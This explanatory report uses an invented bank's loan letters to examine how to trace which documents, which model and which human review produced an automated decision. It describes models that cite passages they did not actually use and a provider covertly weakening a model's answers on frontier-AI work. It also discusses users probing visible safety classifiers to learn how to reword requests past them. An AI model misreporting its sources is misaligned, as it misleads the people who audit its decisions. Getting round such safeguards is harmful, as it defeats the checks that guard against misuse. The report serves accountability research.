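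They ran the same test on three search agents that other teams had trained from this model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully, and one did slightly worse on the web texts. The study would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points but could have missed a smaller one. The lack of improvement isn't surprising, since the rewards never depended on the citations.

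Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another possible reading of their results. Once someone has pasted the words into a passage, the passage does contain them, so a model told to answer only from the passages may be following instructions. They haven't checked by hand how often this explains the result.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, test for memory more directly. They replace a date or number everywhere in the passages with a false one and ask the question again. If the model gives the false value, it has used the passages, and if it repeats the original value, it has used its memory. When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B gave that date. When the passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the model answered 1037 but still cited them.

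The share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen model to 13.3% for the largest, and was 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these answers still included a citation. An earlier version of the test left the passages' titles unedited, so a model could read the true year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Fixing this cut the share for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

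The rate also depends on how far the researchers move the date. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when they moved the date by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date is sensible, so the higher figure partly measures good judgement.

How often the same model answers from memory rather than from a document also depends on the questions. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) also tested Llama 3.1 8B, using questions it could answer without a document. When a passage contradicted the model's answer, the model kept that answer on 37 of 120 questions in one set and on 43 of 779 in another.

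Yu and colleagues point out a limit that all these conflict tests share. If the model's memory and the passage agree, changing the passage shows what the model does under conflict, but not where the original answer came from. This limit applies to C's letter if the model would have written "twelve months" even without the passage.

### Why the citation can move without the answer

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other, and measured whether the model became more likely to cite.

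The decision to cite relied heavily on matching names, such as "Uganda" appearing in both the question and the document. The model's internal state at the answer word was not among the strongest influences. Strengthening the parts of the model involved in citing restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers. Citing and answering therefore seem to be partly separate processes, which would explain how four pasted words could move a citation without changing the answer. The questions were simple and each asked for a single fact, so longer answers may work differently.

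### Removing a document

A more general test is to take a document out of the prompt and see how much less likely the claim becomes. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, defines a document's score as

Pr(claim | document present) − Pr(claim | document removed).

An auditor can feed the model the original claim and multiply the probabilities it gives to the claim's tokens, without having it write a new answer. This applies the but-for test to a document and gives a probability instead of a yes or no.

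The test can fail badly when documents overlap. Suppose the retriever returns the policy clause and a nearly identical paragraph from the branch manual:

| Documents in the prompt | Probability of "twelve months" |
|---|---|
| clause and manual | 0.90 |
| manual only | 0.88 |
| clause only | 0.88 |
| neither | 0.35 |

Removing either document alone lowers the probability by 0.02, but removing both lowers it by 0.55. An auditor who added the two separate effects would get 0.04 and wrongly conclude that the letter hardly depended on the bank's documents. The case is close to overdetermined, like applicant A's refusal. Shapley credit handles it better, giving each document 0.275, the average of its effect when added first (0.53) and when added second (0.02).

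The remaining 0.35 is the probability that the model would write "twelve months" with neither document, whether from memory or from something else in the prompt. It doesn't mean 35% of the letter came from memory. Memory can also act like another copy of the clause. If the model would have written "twelve months" with probability 0.85 without either document, removing both would lower the probability by only 0.05, even if the model had relied on the clause.

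Duplicates are also a problem in real documents. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) reports that a model can still give the same answer after its source is masked if the same fact appears elsewhere in the input. The paper also examined an existing set of test questions whose makers had masked parts of each page in turn and dropped ambiguous cases. They kept 68% of the questions whose fact appeared once, but only 37% of those whose fact had a copy. A method that does well on such questions may do worse on a bank's manuals, where the same rule can appear in several places.

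Exact Shapley credit is feasible only for small numbers of documents, according to *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026). *MaxShapley* (2025) avoids most of the computation by having a language model score how well each source supports each key point of the answer, then dividing the credit based on those scores. Near-duplicate sources share the credit. Because the scores measure only support, a source could receive full credit for a sentence that the model wrote from memory.

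### Many partial removals

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) repeatedly removes many sentences at random from the documents and each time records the log-odds of the original statement, which is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a probability *p*. It then fits a linear model that gives every sentence a weight, with a penalty that keeps most weights at zero. In one example, 32 random removals were enough to estimate weights for 98 sentences, whereas removing the sentences one at a time would take 98 reruns. Fewer reruns are enough because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences.

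This works fairly well on the bank's two documents. Without the penalty, a linear fit to the four rows of the table gives each document a weight of 1.41, so the auditor would see that both matter. But a linear model can only add weights, so it can't represent a second copy that contributes almost nothing. It predicts probabilities of 0.94 with both documents, 0.80 with one and 0.50 with neither, whereas the true values are 0.90, 0.88 and 0.35.

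A document's influence on a claim may also be weak evidence of the claim's origin. Abbas and colleagues tested whether several methods could distinguish answers from memory from answers based on the edited passages. On AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, ContextCite scored 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B, and removing passages one at a time scored at most 0.67 on any model. They argue that removing a passage reduces support for every possible answer, so it doesn't force the model to choose between its memory and the passage. ContextCite scored 0.87 in the smaller test by Yu and colleagues, but that test used a different model and different questions.

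Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim scored 0.51 on average. Abbas and colleagues argue that this was inevitable, because a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. The argument is sound for ordinary letters like C's, but it doesn't fully explain the result. The software missed that the edited passages no longer contained the date the model gave, a mismatch that a simple text search would have caught.

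### Reading the model's internal activity

The most accurate method in that comparison measured how uncertain the model was about the disputed date with and without the passages. If the passages made little difference, the date was more likely to have come from memory. The method's average AUC was 0.79. On Qwen2.5-7B, the AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 when the method had to find the suspicious number itself. At best, 45% of the answers it flagged came from memory, so most flags would have been false alarms.

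The method mainly detects what the model could have answered without the passages. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the original values unaided, but it followed the edited passage for 191 of them. It was still more likely to answer from memory for these 220 values than for the others.

In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the numbers that pass between a model's layers. To get examples with a known source, they removed a name from a passage when the model could recall it unaided and left it in when the model couldn't. The best probes reached an F1 score of 0.96, and a simpler version was 92% to 99% accurate on two other sets of questions. Classifiers given only the text scored 0.65 to 0.68, so differences in wording explain part of the result. Accuracy fell to 72% when the right answer appeared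 in an unrelated paragraph.

When the model could recall an answer and the passage also contained it, the probe labelled 87.1% of answers as coming from the passage. Brink and colleagues take this as a sign that models prefer the passage when both are available. They may be right, but nobody knows the true source in these cases, which matter most for C's letter, so the probe's accuracy on them is unknown.

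Yu and colleagues measured how much a model's internal state changed between an agreeing passage and a contradicting one, and used this to predict which source the model would follow, with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98. The method requires someone to write the contradicting passage first. Detecting whether a model had seen a document in training would at least show that it could have answered from memory. In a May 2026 paper under the same main title, Yu and colleagues reported AUCs of 0.71 to 0.95 for this, using the documents' dates as a stand-in for training records. In their later paper, they used verified training records for different models and got about 0.51, which is close to chance. They had already cautioned in May that the signal could not certify the source of any single answer.

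Someone could also ask the model where its answer came from, but *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) does not establish that such reports are generally accurate.

### What the bank could truthfully tell C

A pass, in this table, means running the model over the text once without writing a new answer.

| Evidence | Cost for each statement | What the bank could say |
|---|---|---|
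| log of retrieved passages | almost nothing | "The model had this clause in its prompt." |
| support check | one run of a small checking model | "This clause says what your letter says." |
| removing documents one at a time | one pass per document, plus one | "Without this clause, the model would have been less likely to write this." |
| many partial removals | 32 to 256 passes | "These sentences had the largest estimated influence on this statement." |
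| uncertainty with and without documents | two passes | "The model could probably have written this without our policy." |
| probe | one pass, after training a probe for that model | "A detector with known error rates classed this as coming from our policy." |
| changing the fact | one new answer | "When we changed the period in the policy, the letter changed too." |

The bank can make the third statement only if there is a large drop in probability. If the drop is small, the bank still can't say that the clause had no influence unless it has also removed every copy and ruled out the model's memory. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed for single removals by running them on a smaller model, but the smaller the model, the less closely its scores match those of the model that wrote the answer.

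A bank that rents its model may be unable to use most of these methods. A probe requires access to the model's internal activity, and the removal and uncertainty methods require token probabilities, which the leading commercial models don't expose, according to Abbas and colleagues. Changing the fact requires only querying the model again. This tests whether letters will follow the policy after the bank amends it, though it can't establish where the twelve months in C's letter came from. The bank should edit every copy of the clause, including any headings, and choose a plausible new period such as eighteen months. The model's wording varies from run to run, so the bank should also generate several letters with each version.

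## Routers and safety filters that change which model answers

The tests for tracing "twelve months" to a document assume that the bank knows which language model wrote C's letter. A bank that rents its model knows only which model name it put in the request. The provider's software may then send the request to another model, or run the named model under instructions the bank never sees.

### Why the named model might not answer

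Providers sometimes change which model answers for commercial reasons. A router can send easy requests to a cheaper model, and a provider that doesn't disclose this can still charge for the expensive one. A provider can also retire a model and forward its requests to a successor, so that old software keeps working. Or it can compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits (quantisation), which makes the model cheaper to run and can slightly change its answers.

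Providers also switch models for safety reasons. The provider runs a classifier, usually a smaller model, that checks the request or the answer for forbidden topics. If the classifier blocks the named model, a fallback may send the request to a second model that the provider considers less dangerous.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) uses "model substitution" to mean a provider covertly running a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. Its examples include quantised versions and random substitution, where only some requests go to the cheaper model. The provider may mean no harm, but the customer's own testing no longer applies. If the bank approved a model after checking 1,000 of its letters, those checks provide little evidence about a different model's letters.

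### Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released one model under two names. It gave Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners and released Fable 5, which had the same weights but more safeguards, to the general public. Anthropic announced that classifiers would detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competitor), and that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer them. Users would get a notice each time. Anthropic expected the switch to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions.

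The announcement left out a fourth safeguard, which appeared only in the system card, a 319-page document about the model's testing and risks. Willison (2026) reproduced the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The safeguard applied to requests about building frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or the systems that train large models. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively, and the user would see no sign that the safeguard was active.

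The system card named three possible methods. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. Steering vectors are numbers added to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights to change the model's behaviour.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If each of those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, about three in ten of their requests would be affected. They probably sent much more than average, which would make the share smaller, though still above the overall 0.03%.

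A log of model names wouldn't have helped them, because Fable 5 wrote the weakened answers and the log would have correctly listed it.

Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that criticism began within hours. Anthropic soon reversed the policy, and a spokesperson told Goldman that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company said it would now visibly send flagged requests about frontier development to Opus 4.8, as it did with other flagged requests, and give developers a reason for each refusal.

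The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the change in an entry for 11 June. The revised card describes the new safeguard instead of the old one, but keeps some material on how the first version related to the model's welfare. Anyone investigating an answer from 9 June therefore needs the earlier edition, or a copy of the passage such as Willison's.

The model was then unavailable for more than two weeks. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on both versions, and Anthropic suspended them for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationalities in real time. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier meant to block a technique that Amazon researchers had found for getting around the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding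 and debugging requests.

Some users noticed a real decline and wrongly concluded that the model itself had become worse. paddo (2026) recalls in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that an outside benchmarking firm took a day to find the cause. A classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8, while the original model's weights hadn't changed.

Published scores show the same effect. In September, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, although the two models share the same weights. paddo attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that reacted to tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also lets testers name Opus 4.8 as a fallback for Fable 5, so a result labelled "Fable 5" may include tasks that Opus completed.

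Anthropic has since narrowed its biology filter with an August update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). By then, requests that still triggered the filter went to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. Fable and Mythos are still two names for one underlying model in the current version, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

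### The argument over hiding a safeguard

Anthropic's main reason for secrecy was that people can probe a visible safeguard. Someone who wants forbidden help can learn from each notice which wording to avoid, and reword the request until the notices stop. To withstand this, a visible classifier has to block many harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. A hidden classifier reveals much less, so Anthropic could target it narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false alarms.

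Visibility had a downside. When Anthropic reversed the policy, its spokesperson warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

Anthropic restricted this work because it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equivalent safeguards, although it says in the system card that it is uncertain how severe that risk is. Its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, but enforcing the rule in software would stop the developers most willing to ignore it.

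Several critics objected to the restriction more than to the secrecy. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would increase its power without slowing the frontier. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that concentrating these abilities slows science. A notice on the screen does not address either objection. Willison welcomed the notice but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals.

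The objection to secrecy is that a person should be able to tell a refusal from a poor answer. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, was appalled at losing access in an "under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology policy, thought "secret sabotage" made it easier to believe that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a review posted on the forum LessWrong, accepts that Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the restriction but calls the original policy a serious mistake.

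The critics have the better case on secrecy, mainly because secrecy makes the classifier's mistakes more harmful. A harmless researcher who sees the notice can rephrase the question, use another company's model or complain. Without the notice, she may spend a week on bad advice or publish a comparison that understates Fable 5's abilities. Although the system card described the policy, she couldn't tell from it whether the policy had been applied to her.

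Anthropic now uses a different deterrent against probing, which is to charge for some refused requests even if the model wrote nothing. *Refusals and fallback*, its guide for developers, says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It applies to refusals involving biology, frontier AI development and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. The charge can do little to deter a patient individual, because a 400-token probe would cost less than half a cent at Fable 5's launch price.

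### What a user or developer can see now

Claude users in Anthropic's own apps see a notice when the model switches, and a label on the response naming the model that wrote it. Switching is on by default. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, users can turn it off, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation.

When a safety classifier blocks a request, developers who connect their own software to Claude get a refusal unless they have asked for fallback to another model. They can name up to three replacement models or leave the choice to Anthropic, which doesn't publish its routing for each model in advance. Nothing else triggers the switch, so if the requested model is overloaded, the developer gets an error message.

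In late November 2026 the developer guide covered Fable 5.1 but did not yet list Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. It describes four places to look:

| Part of the response | What it contains | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| `model` | the model that produced the returned message | any model that declined first |
| `fallback` block | the model that declined, the model that took over, and the category of refusal | later turns sent straight to the replacement |
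| `usage.iterations` | an entry for each attempt, with the model and its token counts | the reason for the switch |
| `stop_details` | the category and a description of a final refusal | everything, if a replacement model answered |

The five named categories are cybersecurity, biology, frontier AI development, extraction of reasoning, and general harms. A refusal can also have no category.

The second row of the table matters most to an auditor. Once a conversation has fallen back, Anthropic's software keeps a record of this for about an hour and sends later turns directly to the replacement model, a practice it calls sticky routing. No model declines those later turns, so they carry no `fallback` block. Suppose a conversation has ten turns, the classifier blocks the second, and sticky routing handles the rest. Opus 4.8 then writes nine answers but only the first carries a `fallback` block,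 so someone counting `fallback` blocks would report one switched answer instead of nine.

The per-attempt record gives the right count. On a sticky turn, it has an entry of type `fallback_message` for Opus 4.8 and no entry for the requested model. The `model` field is also correct, but an investigator has to compare it with the request to notice that a different model answered.

Streaming, in which the answer appears as the model writes it, can also make logs inaccurate. If the classifier acts midway, the first model's text stays and the replacement model continues from it, with a `fallback` block marking the switch. The event that opens the stream names the requested model, so a logging program that reads nothing after that event will credit the whole letter to a model that wrote only part of it.

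A developer can also handle refusals manually by resending the request to another model. The second response is an ordinary Opus response, and only the developer's own log connects it to the refusal.

These details have changed since the launch. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) described a launch-day system with three categories and a marker that gave no reason for the switch. If the classifier blocked a streamed request before any output, the stream began with the replacement model's answer, and no event marked the change. According to the current guide, the stream now begins with a `fallback` block in that case. A missing marker may therefore mean something different in a June log than in a November one.

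The replacement also depends on the date and the topic. Fable's biology requests went to Opus 4.8 in June and to Opus 5 from August, while cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 falls back to Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and to Opus 5 for biology and frontier AI development. Anthropic says in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* that it blocks outright any attempt to extract the model's reasoning. A record that a request fell back is therefore incomplete unless it names the model that took over.

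### Triggers the user never typed

Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including stored memory, files, search results and material from connected services. At the invented bank, this would include the applicant's file and the retrieved policy passages. If a borrower's business plan described a toxicology laboratory, her file might trigger the biology classifier, and a different model would draft her letter, even though neither she nor the loan officer had asked about biology.

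The bank's own instructions can also cause a refusal. Anthropic warns developers that asking for the model's reasoning, such as in an output field called "reasoning" or "trace", commonly triggers the extraction category. Anthropic recommends no replacement model for these refusals, so the bank would get no letter. A bank trying to be more accountable could cause this by asking the model to save its full reasoning for auditors. Anthropic advises asking instead for a short explanation or the evidence behind a result, or using the summarised reasoning it provides separately.

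Anthropic tells the bank's software which model answered, but the bank decides whether to include any of these fields in its letter to the borrower.

### ChatGPT's safety routing in 2025

OpenAI had faced similar complaints nine months earlier. In September 2025 it began testing a system that moved ChatGPT conversations on sensitive or emotional subjects to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system chose a model separately for each message, that any switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active "when asked" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

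This was disclosure on request, which helps only people who already suspect a switch. Because the model could change from one message to the next, someone who asked at the end of a conversation might learn which model wrote the latest message but not which wrote the one that had seemed odd. A language model can also be wrong about its own identity unless the surrounding software supplies it.

Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that users couldn't turn the routing off and that it wasn't very clear when switches happened. Paying subscribers complained of "secret safety routers". Turley's statement and Nield's report both describe the early days of a test, so neither is evidence of how ChatGPT routes messages in late 2026.

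OpenAI had a weaker case for secrecy than Anthropic did, because OpenAI's stated purpose was to protect people in distress, few of whom would be trying to defeat the filter. A notice might still upset someone who had just written about something painful, but OpenAI could have put a small label on the reply, as Anthropic's apps do.

### Testing a provider from outside

All the disclosures so far come from the provider. An outsider who doesn't trust them has to work from the answers, usually by comparing a batch with answers from a known copy of the model.

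*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes one such comparison for models whose weights are public. The auditor sends a prompt to the provider, runs it many times on a local copy, and scores every response. The auditor then ranks the provider's response among the local ones by score, so with 100 local responses the rank can be anything from 1 to 101. If the provider is running the same model in the same way, its ranks over many prompts should be spread evenly. A statistical test measures how uneven they are.

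The test is meant to use ordinary-looking prompts because a dishonest provider could recognise strange ones and send those to the genuine model.

Honest providers cause a different difficulty, because they run the same model at different temperatures (which set how random the output is), add hidden instructions, or penalise repeated words, usually without documenting it. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, is an attempt to account for these differences.

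1. The auditor sends, say, 200 ordinary prompts and collects one response to each.
2. A local copy of the claimed model reads each response and calculates how surprising every token was. The surprisal of a token with probability *p* is −ln *p*.
3. Each response gets a score, *z* = Σ(*s<sub>t</sub>* − *H<sub>t</sub>*) / √(Σ*σ<sub>t</sub>*²), where *s<sub>t</sub>* is the surprisal of token *t*, *H<sub>t</sub>* is the surprisal the model would expect at that point, and *σ<sub>t</sub>*² is its variance.
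4. The auditor picks the temperature that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero. This removes differences that affect the whole batch, as a provider's settings tend to.
5. The auditor counts the responses that still score above 3. If there are more than honest settings would explain, the provider fails.

Suppose a letter's expected total surprisal under the model is 80, with a standard deviation of 8. A letter with a total of 84 scores 0.5, which is unremarkable. One with a total of 110 scores 3.75 and counts as atypical.

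The researchers set the limit in the last step by running the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and using the most lenient threshold that any of them required. They then tested the method with two models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, on 26 real endpoints (services offering a model) that they classed as honest. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%.

Dishonest providers were simulated by mixing real responses from cheaper models into a batch from the claimed model. The table shows how often 200 requests were enough to detect a substitute for Qwen3.8-27B when the auditor kept the provider's default settings.

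| Substitute | 5% of requests | 10% of requests | 25% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows are the same model from different hosts. Doubling the number of requests raised the detection rate at 10% substitution to 93% for the first but left the second at zero. At 10% substitution, 13 of the 16 combinations tested had a detection rate of at least 69%. The three exceptions were all versions of Qwen3.6-27B, whose outputs are presumably closest to its successor's.

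Under the same calibration, the rank-based test and an older test called MET never detected 10% substitution by the main substitutes with 200 requests. *API-TAIL* used adapted versions of both tests, and they missed the substitution partly because the wide range of honest settings required a lenient threshold. That range is hard to narrow, because the new test would have failed the model developer's own endpoint if the range had not included repetition penalties.

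An audit takes a few minutes of computing and costs less than 16 cents in fees, but if cheating is rare, most of the providers it flags could be honest. If 50 of 1,000 Gemma providers replaced 10% of their answers with those of Gemma's cheaper relative, the test would catch nearly all 50 at its default settings. It would also flag about 66 of the 950 honest providers if they all had the highest measured false-alarm rate. Repeating the audit would clear providers flagged by chance, but not one whose unusual settings trigger a false alarm every time.

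Even a correct verdict applies only to the batch as a whole. It can't establish that a substitute wrote C's letter, because a substitute's output is often quite normal for the claimed model, and a response that did come from the claimed model occasionally scores above 3.

The two papers also disagree about what counts as substitution. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* includes quantised models. *API-TAIL* accepts 8-bit weights as an honest way to run a model and puts 4-bit versions in a separate group. A bank that cares about the difference should specify the precision in its contract, because a provider could pass the *API-TAIL* test with an 8-bit model that the first paper would count as a substitution.

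The largest limitation of these comparisons is that they require the claimed model's weights. The weights of Fable 5 and ChatGPT's models are secret, so outsiders, including the customers most affected by the episode in June, can't run the comparisons on them. Those customers could have compared Fable's answers over time, but they could not have told from a change whether Anthropic had altered the model, the prompt or the safeguards.

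### Signed evidence from the hardware

In hardware attestation, a processor with a protected area of memory computes a hash of the software and weights loaded there, then signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one. If software inside the protected area also signs each response, the customer can link an individual response to one set of weights, which comparing batches of responses cannot do.

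Anyone can compute the expected hash of a public model, but if the model is secret, the customer has to get the hash from the provider or from an auditor who has examined the model. A match with the auditor's hash shows only that the provider is still running the model the auditor examined. Unlike a statistical test, this evidence has no false-alarm rate. It depends on the chip's design and on nobody having extracted the key, and if either fails, a forged signature looks the same as a real one.

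Attestation also covers only what went into the hash. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so a signed hash of the weights would be identical for both. The hash would also have been the same if Anthropic had weakened an answer by changing the prompt or steering the model's internal activity. To reveal such changes, the hash would have to cover the software that prepares the prompt and runs the model, and someone independent would have to read that software first.

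## When a human reviewer counts as the decider

The loan officer's signature on applicant A's refusal letter shows only that somebody using her account confirmed the decline, whereas a signed hash can show which software a chip ran. The officer may have read the whole file and agreed with the software, or she may have confirmed fifty declines at once. In both cases, the provenance graph would show one confirming activity and one officer. An auditor needs records of the review itself to tell whether she decided anything.

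### What to record about a review

The time a reviewer spends on each case is the easiest thing to log. A very short time, such as two seconds on a loan file, can show that she didn't read it, but a long time proves little because she may have left the file open while doing something else. Time pressure also seems to change how people judge. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a literature review from France's data-protection regulator, cites research in which people with very little time to decide stayed close to the algorithm's suggestion.

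The log should also show whether the reviewer saw the recommendation before forming her own view. Barot describes an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave doctors diagnostic advice labelled as coming from either an algorithm or a person, although people had written all of it. The more expert doctors rated the advice lower when it was labelled as AI, but its quality affected their diagnoses whatever the label. Barot suggests that the doctors may not have made up their minds before the advice arrived. If so, warning them not to trust machines would do little good, and having them reach a diagnosis before seeing the advice might do more.

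The bank could ask the officer for a provisional answer before showing her the recommendation, and keep both that answer and her final one. Suppose she enters "lend" for applicant B, sees the score of 0.82, and then declines. The recommendation very probably changed her mind. If she enters "decline" before seeing the score, she and the credit model would each have refused B without the other, so B's refusal is overdetermined too. This works only if the file reveals nothing about the score. In the money-laundering audit, the researchers hid a score from the judge, but the evidence still carried traces of it.

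Whether the officer counts as the decider also depends on what she saw besides the system's output. If she saw only a score and a recommendation, she couldn't notice that the file belonged to someone else or that a flood had caused the applicant's bankruptcy. A log of the documents she opened would show whether she could have found such an error, but not whether she looked for it.

The officer also needs the power to overturn the system's decision, and permission in the bank's policy is only part of that. The bankers Lee and colleagues interviewed had software that gave them few ways to record an exception. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) summarises an early view from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) that reviewers need the authority to override a system and the confidence that nobody will penalise them for it. If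 the officer has to fill in a form and talk to her manager every time she overrides the system, the record should show that as well.

### Ten overturned out of a thousand

The overturn rate is the figure people most often ask for, and it is easy to misread. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 80 are wrong. The officer overturns 10 and is right about 8 of them. Her review changes 1% of outcomes and catches 10% of the errors. The other 72 errors go through and she adds 2 of her own, so the bank makes 74 wrong decisions instead of 80.

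This imaginary officer is clearly using some information about the cases, even though she lets 99% of recommendations stand and so looks like a rubber stamp. Of the 10 recommendations she overturned, 8 were wrong. If she had picked 10 files at random, fewer than one would have been wrong on average. The table compares her with two other imaginary officers who also overturn 10 recommendations each.

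| Officer | Wrong recommendations | Rightly overturned | Errors caught | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the officer in the example | 80 | 8 | 10% | 74 |
| one who overturns at random | 80 | 0.8 on average | 1% | about 88 |
| a careful one with better software | 10 | 10 | 100% | 0 |

All three have an overturn rate of 1%. The rate depends on both how often the software is wrong and how carefully the officer reads, so a low rate alone proves nothing. A high rate isn't reassuring either. Barot cites a study by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), in which people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes tended to reject its forecasts in favour of human forecasts that had up to twice the error rate.

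In real lending, the bank couldn't fill in the table's second column. It finds out when a borrower defaults, but it never learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid. It can get round this by planting errors:

1. It takes old files where the right answer is beyond dispute, and attaches a wrong recommendation to each.
2. It mixes them into the officer's queue so that they look like any other case, and stops them before a letter goes out.
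3. It counts how many she catches, and also how many sound recommendations she overturns, since an officer who rejected everything would catch every plant.

Airport security services do something similar when they project images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags. Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate of how many the officer catches. If she catches 2 of 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be from 1% to 32%, while 10 of 100 narrows the range to between 5% and 18%. The result holds only for errors like the planted ones, so an officer who spots an income with an extra zero may still miss that a bankruptcy on file belongs to the applicant's brother.

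In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 45%. Even they followed wrong suggestions often enough that their signatures would have been weak evidence of independent judgement. This was an experiment, so radiologists may do better or worse in daily practice.

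The combined accuracy of the officer and the software can also hide the officer's deference. In a psychiatric study by Jacobs and colleagues (2021), which Barot also reviews, clinicians chose treatments for fictitious patients with or without a recommendation from a machine-learning system. Both groups did about equally well, and both did worse than the system alone. The recommendations still influenced the clinicians, although these averages don't show it. When the system was wrong, clinicians who saw its recommendation did worse than those who didn't. Clinicians who knew such systems well were less likely to follow a recommendation, whether it was good or bad.

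### Bulk denials at Cigna

The best-documented dispute over whether human review was real concerns the American health insurer Cigna. Its PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") process uses a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses for which Cigna accepts each one. Software flags claims that don't match the list, and a medical director, a doctor on Cigna's staff, signs the denials. In March 2023, the news outlets ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022. According to internal documents, the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. A former Cigna doctor described submitting 50 denials at a time in ten seconds.

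Cigna says the figure of 1.2 seconds is inaccurate, but the number of denials also suggests that reviews took only seconds. An internal spreadsheet listed 121,000 denials for one medical director in January and February 2022. If she had worked 40 eight-hour days and done nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds for each claim. One weakness of this calculation is that it relies on former Cigna doctors, who told ProPublica that the numbers were denials. Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about them.

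Whether ten seconds is enough depends on what the doctor has to decide. A doctor can check in a few seconds whether a code is on a list, but not whether a particular patient needed a test. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by both sides of a lawsuit over PxDx, Cigna says its medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information from the claim before approving a denial. Former employees told ProPublica that the directors never saw patients' records.

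ProPublica followed one patient, a physician, whose claim for a $350 vitamin D test Cigna had denied. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient had no earlier record of a deficiency, the condition the test was meant to detect. An outside reviewer then read his medical record and found the test necessary. In one document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal, so it would have learned of few such errors.

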